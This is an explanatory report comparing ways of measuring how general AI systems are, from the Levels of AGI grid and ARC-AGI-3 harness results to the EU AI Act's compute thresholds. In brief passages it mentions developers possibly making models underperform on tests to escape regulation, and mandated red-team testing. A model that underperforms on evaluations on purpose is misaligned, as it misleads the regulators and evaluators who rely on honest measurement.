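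The OECD's ratings can differ greatly from those in Levels of AGI. Software that plans logistics better than any person gets only Level 2 for problem solving from the OECD, which considers how much of the human ability a system covers, because such software covers very little of it. Levels of AGI considers how well a system does its own task, so it would rate the same software as superhuman. The top ratings also differ, since an OECD rating of 5 means AI has matched the human ability, while Level 5 in Levels of AGI means it has surpassed everyone.

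| System | Levels of AGI | OpenAI's stages | OECD indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 | Emerging AGI | Chatbot | 3 for language, 2 for social interaction |
| AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go | Superhuman Narrow | None | 3 for creativity |
| Superhuman logistics software | Superhuman Narrow | None | 2 for problem solving |

OpenAI has not rated the last two systems, but neither fits its descriptions. AlphaZero scores 3 for creativity, above the OECD's 2 for language models, because it found strategies that surprised human players, while language models stay closer to what people have already written.

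The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. In June 2026, its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page listed the new exposure measure but no revised ratings, so the published levels still described AI as of November 2024.

### Choosing the people to compare with

A percentile requires a group of people and a way to rank them, and many tasks lack one or the other. For writing a poem, "skilled adults" could mean everyone who can rhyme or only published poets, and judges will disagree about which poems are better. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be defined more precisely. The OECD objects to the top level in particular because "outperforms 100% of humans" is abstract and difficult to measure.

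*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* addresses much of this by proposing a specific comparison group: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI. It also proposes using the 99th percentile rather than the sample's maximum, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

This makes it possible to calculate the percentiles but lowers the bar for specialised work. Few people with only a secondary education can draft a merger agreement, so a system could beat 99% of the sample and still be worse than most lawyers. The original comparison with skilled adults avoids this problem. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives a good reason for keeping it: employers fill most jobs with specialists, not people chosen at random.

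*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human comparisons altogether. It argues that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities, and that researchers should measure how quickly a system learns important new tasks, including ones that people can't do. The OECD compares AI with humans because human abilities change slowly, so a scale tied to them stays useful while AI improves, and because people outside the field can understand such a scale. But its scales are inconsistent, with some comparing AI with average people and others with experts.

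### Uneven abilities

A single level is most informative when a system's abilities are about equally good, but language models' abilities are uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. Researchers call this uneven boundary the "jagged frontier". More computing doesn't always make abilities more even. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists earlier findings that larger models can do worse on certain tests and that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy.

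Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Model A beats every human at 45 of them and performs like an unskilled person at the other 55. Model B matches the median skilled adult at all 100. Model B is Competent AGI, while Model A is only Emerging AGI. Yet Model A would be far more useful for those 45 tasks, and far more dangerous if they included breaking into computers.

The rule also has no exact cut-off. Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be "a very high percentage" but probably below 100%. A model that matched skilled adults at 80 of the tasks might or might not qualify.

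Users also often can't tell in advance which tasks a model will fail. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) notes that people tend to compensate for their weaknesses, as when a student works harder after a bad mark. It contrasts this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which repeatedly failed to propose valid chess endgame positions. Claude Code didn't write a short program to check them, though it had already loaded chess software it could have used to do so. A skilled person with the same average score would probably have noticed the problem, so users can't easily predict this kind of failure from the average.

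Morris and colleagues expected uneven performance and recommended that developers publish the mix of levels for each model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* replaces the single level with a profile of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The profile would show a weakness in any system that fell below the human median on even one faculty, however well it did on the rest. This describes a system better than a single level does, but the profile's designers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well a score on each faculty predicts performance in real work. They recommend also testing a system on its intended job.

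The grid has a similar difficulty with breadth. Lassiter and Bent report that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for having only two categories, narrow and general, and proposed five grades of generality instead.

### Placing newer models without an agreed test

Morris and colleagues did not publish a benchmark with the grid. They left open which tasks a benchmark should include and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be required. Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, they proposed a "living" benchmark to which testers would keep adding tasks.

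The 2026 follow-up proposes that evaluators use private tasks the AI has not seen in training, and that an independent party check both the tasks and the scores. It does not yet report results, and its published profiles are of invented systems. It describes existing tests as inadequate, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the grid has no set procedure for revisions and that its future remains tied to the laboratory that wrote it, though it does not take this as a sign that DeepMind placed any model on the grid strategically.

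Later placements therefore rest on judgement. Todd notes that the 2025 revision of the paper still put AI at Emerging, and that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as Competent AGI and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

By contrast, the research company Forrester applies the label "competent AGI" to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026). But its definition only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is closer to Competent Narrow AI on the grid. Amodei's remark about Claude also concerns a single skill. Neither claim shows that a model has moved up to Competent AGI. But no one can confirm that "Emerging" is still the right level for models this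 much newer than the 2023 ChatGPT until somebody compares them with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks.

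## Measuring how general a system is

The *Levels of AGI* grid separates narrow systems from general ones but has no test for deciding which column a system belongs in. It is easy to tell a transcription tool from a chat assistant, but harder to place a transcription product that contains a general model, or to say which of two chat assistants is more general. Researchers have tried counting the tasks a system can do, averaging its scores over a set of mental abilities, finding the hardest tasks it can usually do, and measuring how efficiently it learns something new. These methods can give very different results for the same system.

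### Four tests and a transcription tool

A 2022 draft of the AI Act defined general-purpose systems as those that perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, so a simple dictation app would have qualified. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) warned that the draft might even cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The paper cites a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose and another 13% were unsure. It assesses four possible tests for generality, all of which depend on what counts as a distinct task.

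Quantity is the number of distinct tasks a system can do, and the count depends on how finely tasks are divided. O*NET, a database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements and a separate list of about 300 broader work activities. The longer list treats recommending economic policies and advising on them as different tasks. On a list that detailed, captioning a film, typing up a hearing and taking a doctor's dictation could count as three tasks. One proposal that Uuk and colleagues cite would set the threshold for generality at around ten tasks, so a transcription tool might come close to passing, even though it should fail because it can only transcribe.

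The performance test counts only the tasks that a system does well. It excludes basic autocomplete programs from the general-purpose class because, although one could in theory write a whole report, the report would be useless. A transcription tool may do very well at transcription, but that does not show that it can do other tasks. Evaluators would also have to agree on a benchmark and a pass mark for every task on the list.

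Adaptability is how easily a system takes on a new task, whether from an instruction, a few examples or some extra training. A CTC recogniser would fail this test because it can't follow instructions, but a recogniser with a full language model as its decoder might pass. Adaptability is the most useful of the four tests for a transcription product, since it can reveal a general model behind a narrow interface. Uuk and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on the language model GPT-3. Players found prompts that gave them access to the rest of GPT-3's abilities.

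Emergence is the appearance of new abilities as developers make a model larger or train it for longer. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may do things that a model of the same design with 1 billion can't. By 2022 researchers had listed more than 100 such abilities in language models. Enlarging a pure speech recogniser would probably improve its transcripts but not teach it arithmetic. But evaluators can't conclude that a system is narrow just because they haven't seen emergent abilities, since some abilities show up only when someone happens to try the right input.

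Uuk and colleagues would classify a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the tests, although they think the tests work best together. Under this rule, a badly drawn task list would be enough to classify a transcription tool as general-purpose. They also warn that developers might fail a test on purpose to avoid regulation.

### Ten domains and a score out of 100

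*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The paper adapts it into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a system with all the abilities scores 100.

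The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models. The column for a perfect transcriber is calculated from their scoring weights, for an imaginary tool that transcribes speech without mistakes but can do nothing else.

| Domain | Perfect transcriber | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 4 | 10 |
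| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **4** | **27** | **57** |

The transcriber gets all its points from auditory processing. Speech recognition is worth 4 of the 10 points in that domain, the quality of the system's own voice 3, and distinguishing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm and judging music 1 each. A perfect transcriber therefore scores 4 out of 10 for auditory processing and 4 out of 100 overall. GPT-4 could not process audio, so it scores lower than the transcriber in this domain, but its total is 23 points higher. GPT-5 also earned the full 4 points for speech recognition. A specialised tool that transcribed more accurately than GPT-5 would score no higher on speech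 recognition, because once a system is good enough at one task, it can gain points only from other tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, and people grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to raise a score by training on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose equal weights, but accept that others would be reasonable.

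GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The tests include recalling the plot of a film from last weekend and following a formatting rule that the user explained earlier in the week. Many products work around this gap by giving the model a very long text to reread or by letting it search for information. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and doesn't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Of the five example systems, this weakness would limit the open-ended learning agent most. It can save notes to a file, but it has to find and reread the right ones before it can build on last week's work.

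In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Newer models may have improved in any of the ten domains, so 57% is not a good estimate of how general the best systems are now.

A low total, like a low performance level, doesn't mean a system is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a cyberattack on a power grid could arrive before AGI.

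### The effect of a single zero

The total out of 100 is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to store a memory. They recommend publishing the full profile alongside it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes the average. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root:

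geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × ... × sₙ)^(1/n)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the system's percentage scores in n domains. If a system scores 50 in each of two domains, its arithmetic and geometric means are both 50. If it scores 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is still 50, but the geometric mean is 30. If it scores 100 and 0, the geometric mean is 0.

The perfect transcriber has nine zeros, so its geometric mean is 0 instead of 4. Few people would object, since it can do only one thing. But GPT-5 has a zero too:

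(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by the arithmetic mean but no more general than the transcriber by the geometric mean. Memory storage accounts for the whole difference, because the geometric mean of the other nine domains is about 58.

The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 1%, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 39. If the score rose to 30%, the geometric mean would be about 54, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60. No test of memory is precise enough for the difference between 0% and 1% to matter that much.

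Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, not 0, because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from collapsing. A smaller number would have given a lower score, so the 16 reflects that choice more than anything GPT-5 can do. (He also starts from an arithmetic mean of 58, one point above the published total.)

He doesn't recommend relying on the geometric mean alone. Both means belong to a family with an adjustable exponent, p:

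M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + ... + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7. GPT-5 therefore still looks much more general than GPT-4, but much further from AGI than its total of 57 suggests.

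Fourati's supporting evidence is weaker. He points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these results are closer to 24 than to 58. But percentages on different tests don't share a unit, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

A stricter average also makes the grouping of tests more important. GPT-5 scored zero for rhythm and for musical judgement. When Fourati takes geometric means within each domain, GPT-5's auditory score falls from about 60% to almost nothing. That understates its auditory ability, since it got full marks for speech recognition. Whether a weakness should count as a bottleneck depends on the job, because a model that can't judge music may still be able to run an office.

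### DeepMind's ten abilities

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also divides intelligence into ten, but in different places. Eight of its abilities are basic building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech, movements or computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking
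- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an unhelpful response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic abilities at once.

This division changes which weaknesses stand out. Hendrycks and colleagues give knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing a domain each, and GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in those three domains. DeepMind's taxonomy treats knowledge of the world as part of memory. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several domains and give only 2 points to working out what other people know or believe. A system with excellent mathematics but very poor social skills would therefore look better on their scale than on DeepMind's.

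A transcription tool would score mainly on perception and generation, because it takes in speech and produces text. Reporting a separate score for each ability avoids the argument over averages but gives no single number for ranking systems.

Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests to fill the gaps in existing ones, according to its announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Executive functions were among the abilities that most needed new tests. An open-ended learning agent would rely on executive functions, learning, attention and metacognition to choose sensible subgoals and notice when it had misunderstood something.

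### The hardest tasks a model can usually do

Averages of test results also ignore differences in difficulty between tests. A model that scores 80% on an easy test may be less able than one that scores 40% on a hard test. Burden and colleagues address this by rating the difficulty of each question. They designed their four-step procedure to help apply the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

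1. Evaluators decide exactly what they are testing, including any tools the model may use.
2. They exclude models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions may be written, spoken or in the form of a few worked examples.
3. They measure the model's ability in four domains.
4. They combine the four results into one score.

A CTC recogniser stops at the second step, however accurate it is. A transcription product built on a large language model continues to the third step if the evaluators test the underlying model, but it might not if they test the finished product, which may have only a record button.

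The four domains, chosen from a list of 14, are attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues left out others, such as physical movement, because a model can be general-purpose without them.

For the third step, they recommend ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels). A language model reads each question and follows a written guide to rate how much of each ability the question requires. A question about one simple sum in a long contract, for example, might require a lot of attention but little reasoning. The ADeLe collection contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and human reviewers have checked the automatic ratings.

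Evaluators then test the model and group its answers by level of demand. Suppose it answers 90% of the questions correctly at reasoning level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. Its reasoning ability is 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time. When evaluators measure reasoning at a given level, they discard questions that make a higher demand on another ability. Otherwise, a model might fail to add up figures in a long contract because it never found them, and the evaluators would underrate its reasoning.

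Burden and colleagues would like to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in ten could answer a level 1 question, one in a hundred a level 2 question and one in a thousand a level 3 question. This would make the scores much easier to interpret, but it would be difficult at the highest levels. Confirming that a question belonged at level 5 could take about 100,000 volunteers, so evaluators would have to extrapolate from easier questions or recruit specialists.

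The study applies the method to 15 language models. The table lists six of them, scored by arithmetic mean, and shows whether each would count as general-purpose at four possible thresholds.

| Model | Score | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
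| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Models that pass, out of all 15** | | **8** | **8** | **4** | **1** |

Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.0 halves the number of general-purpose models, and raising it to 4.5 leaves only o1. The type of average matters much less. GPT-4o scores 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84 on the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. Language models do fairly well in all four domains, so there are no zeros to lower the geometric and harmonic means, unlike GPT-5's zero for memory storage.

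Burden and colleagues favour a threshold of 4.0 as an illustration, but don't commit to one. They say 4.0 captures the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, but in their own table GPT-4o falls below 4.0 on all three means. A threshold of 3.75 would fit their reasoning better, because it would include GPT-4o and the four models that pass at 4.0, and exclude the other ten.

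The models around that line also show how much the choice of domains matters. The text-only DeepSeek model, with only 14 billion parameters, outscores GPT-4o, which can also work with images and speech. Burden and colleagues require competence in only one medium, so GPT-4o gets no credit for the others. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, seeing and hearing are worth up to 20 points.

Burden and colleagues also consider setting a pass mark for each domain, with a rule such as three passes out of four. This rule allows for one weak domain, but a model near the threshold can change category if its score in a single domain changes slightly. Because the category brings legal duties, a developer may have a reason to make a model underperform. Burden and colleagues therefore recommend controlled test conditions and regular updates to the questions and threshold.

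### Efficiency at learning new tasks

A model can do well on many tasks because its training covered them. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at familiar tasks is poor evidence of intelligence, and that researchers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a system that had memorised solutions to a thousand tasks could be less general than one that knew only ten but could learn new ones quickly.

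The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. ARC Prize, which runs them, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching what changes on the screen, then plan how to reach the goal. The games avoid specialised knowledge, so wide reading should not help much.

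ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the players who finished it. An AI that completes a level only after thousands of random attempts has learned less efficiently than a person who needed thirty actions.

A transcription tool couldn't start a game, because it has no way to choose an action. Until recently the best chat models did little better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, though people were already using both for a wide range of work. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% under conditions designed around OpenAI's features. In one run under the OpenAI-specific conditions,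 it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many per level.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. Astra kept notes on where objects were and what each control did, in a shorthand it made up for the game.

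The two approaches give this achievement very different weight. Hendrycks and colleagues count the abstract reasoning that ARC-AGI tests as part of on-the-spot reasoning, a domain where GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points. A model otherwise identical to GPT-5 but with perfect on-the-spot reasoning would score 60 instead of 57. Someone who defines intelligence as efficient learning could consider the same improvement most of what GPT-5 lacked.

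Efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 is a limited kind of generality. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they don't test whether a system can remember a lesson a week later or understand an upset customer. ARC Prize says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it is not claiming Astra is AGI. A high score is therefore better evidence about a task agent facing unfamiliar software than about an open-ended learning agent. Counting actions also ignores the computing needed to choose each one, and Astra's standard run at maximum effort cost about $26,000.

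### Scores that depend on the harness

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because the same model was run with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents a task to a model, passes on its actions and determines what information carries over between steps. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

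Evaluators can also set how much reasoning the model does before it acts. ARC Prize published results for both harnesses at six settings, four of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, beat its best score with the standard harness by 34 points. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes).

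OpenAI had already seen this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI was reporting on its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra show a similar effect.

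As a result, comparisons between models are easily distorted. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. Many reports compare this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web admits that it made the same mistake. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

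Researchers disagree about which kind of result truly measures a model. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably sympathize, since they think search tools and long contexts can hide a weak memory. DeepMind's researchers prefer to test the whole system, partly because outsiders often can't separate its parts. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they acknowledge that, by this measure, a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

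The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher comparing two models needs to use the same harness for both. Someone judging what a system could do, for good or harm, needs the harness that produces its best performance, so 99.9% is the better guide to Astra's capability on these games. A low score from a basic harness could be falsely reassuring, because a user might later connect the same model to a better harness.

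ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, one to handle combat and one to predict where the patrols would go. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

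## Where the law separates narrow from general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, so the European Commission needs a way to recognise these models even though researchers have not agreed on how to measure generality. These duties are separate from the Act's risk classes, which depend on how a system is used, for example to score job applicants. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the law, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission estimates those capabilities mainly from training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model.

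### The legal definition and the Commission's test

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and that developers can build into a variety of other products. The definition applies regardless of how the company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

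The Act doesn't specify how many tasks a model must perform, or how well. Its preamble suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human-written labels. But it doesn't define "a large amount".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test with two conditions:

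- The model's training compute is greater than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). One such operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text description.

The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output supports so many tasks. It accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can draw almost anything a user describes.

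The test is only indicative. Whether a model is general-purpose depends on whether it can in fact do a wide range of tasks, so a model may pass the test without being general-purpose, or fail it and still be general-purpose. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### A transcription model that passes the compute test

The Commission does not consider a model general-purpose if all it can do competently is transcribe speech, even when the test indicates otherwise. One of its examples is a model that a developer trains specifically for transcription, using 10²⁴ FLOP. The model meets both conditions of the test, because its training compute is ten times the threshold and a transcript is text.

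The guidelines go through several other models with the same training compute.

| Model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | Passes the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Speech to text | Yes | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Text to speech | Yes | No, if it can only read text aloud |
| Music from text prompts and lyrics | Yes, because it sings words | No, if it can only make music |
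| Chess or video games | No | No, if it can only play games |
| Weather forecasting | No | No, if it can only model the weather |

The rules cover neither the transcription model nor the chess model, but for different reasons. The chess model fails the test because it doesn't produce language, images or video. The transcription model meets the test, so its developer has to rely on the exception and should be ready to show that the model can't do much else.

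That is easy for a CTC recogniser but harder for one with a large language model as its decoder, because the exception may not apply if the model can also summarise a meeting or answer questions about it.

A company that sells a transcription product built on another developer's model usually doesn't take on the legal duties that come with the model. According to the European Commission, it takes on duties of its own if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If a language model took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a company adapting it for medical dictation would take on these duties only if the adaptation used more than 10²³ FLOP. Few companies would come close, and one that exceeded the threshold would only have to document its own changes and the new training data.

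In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) initially proposed a lower threshold of 10²² FLOP for models that generate text or images. Developers would have been able to rebut the presumption that a model above this threshold was general-purpose, as in the consultation's example of a transcription model trained with 10²³ FLOP. The consultation also suggested that a model trained only on computer code might be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The final guidelines dropped the code example and count code as a kind of text.

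The Commission raised the figure because universities and non-profit groups had trained several of the models behind the lower one purely for research. It decided that these models did not represent the ones the law should cover. In July 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ as the threshold.

### How to calculate training compute

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

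C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

A model with 1 billion parameters reaches the first threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

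6 × 10⁹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same data would take 100 times as much compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP. This is the Act's second threshold, above which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can pass the test while a larger one fails. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with only 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so it used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and falls below the threshold. The first model is less than a sixth the size of the second, and has fewer than the billion parameters that the Act's preamble mentions. If the smaller model were too weak to do many tasks competently, its developer could use the same exception that applies to the transcription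 model.

Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware records, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The Commission applies this method to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The result is about 10²³ FLOP. A thousand of those chips could finish the training in a little over eight days.

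Either estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly over the second threshold, and still be within that margin.

### Systemic risk

The Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm that the most advanced general-purpose models could cause, such as harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights that spreads through the many products built on a model. It classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities.

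The count for this second threshold is broader. It includes, for example, the computation a developer uses to generate private training data with another model. If the developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. It can leave out the computation used for safety tests and failed experiments.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Since developers reserve chips long before a large training run, they may have to do so before training begins.

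The developer can argue in its notification that the model should not be in the class. Its evidence might include actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. Safety measures don't justify an exemption, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks that the safeguards are meant to control. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. After the Commission accepts an argument, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

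The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months, but needs new reasons.

### Duties and enforcement

Developers of all general-purpose models have duties that mainly concern information and copyright. If a model crosses the second threshold, its developer must also look for dangers and reduce them.

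| Class | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above, and also test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack |

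Developers who release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence can skip the documentation and the EU representative, but not the copyright policy or the summary. They lose these exemptions if the model poses a systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which has risk tiers of its own.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission can evaluate a model before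 its release.

The Commission used the first of these powers within a month. On 29 August 2026 its AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the models.

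The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI systems but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of certain systems built on these models, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing breaches. If a company makes both a language model and the chat assistant that runs on it, the AI Office now oversees both.

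### Company size in American state laws

The EU's thresholds apply to a model regardless of its developer's size. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 combine a test of the model's compute or cost with a test of the company's size.

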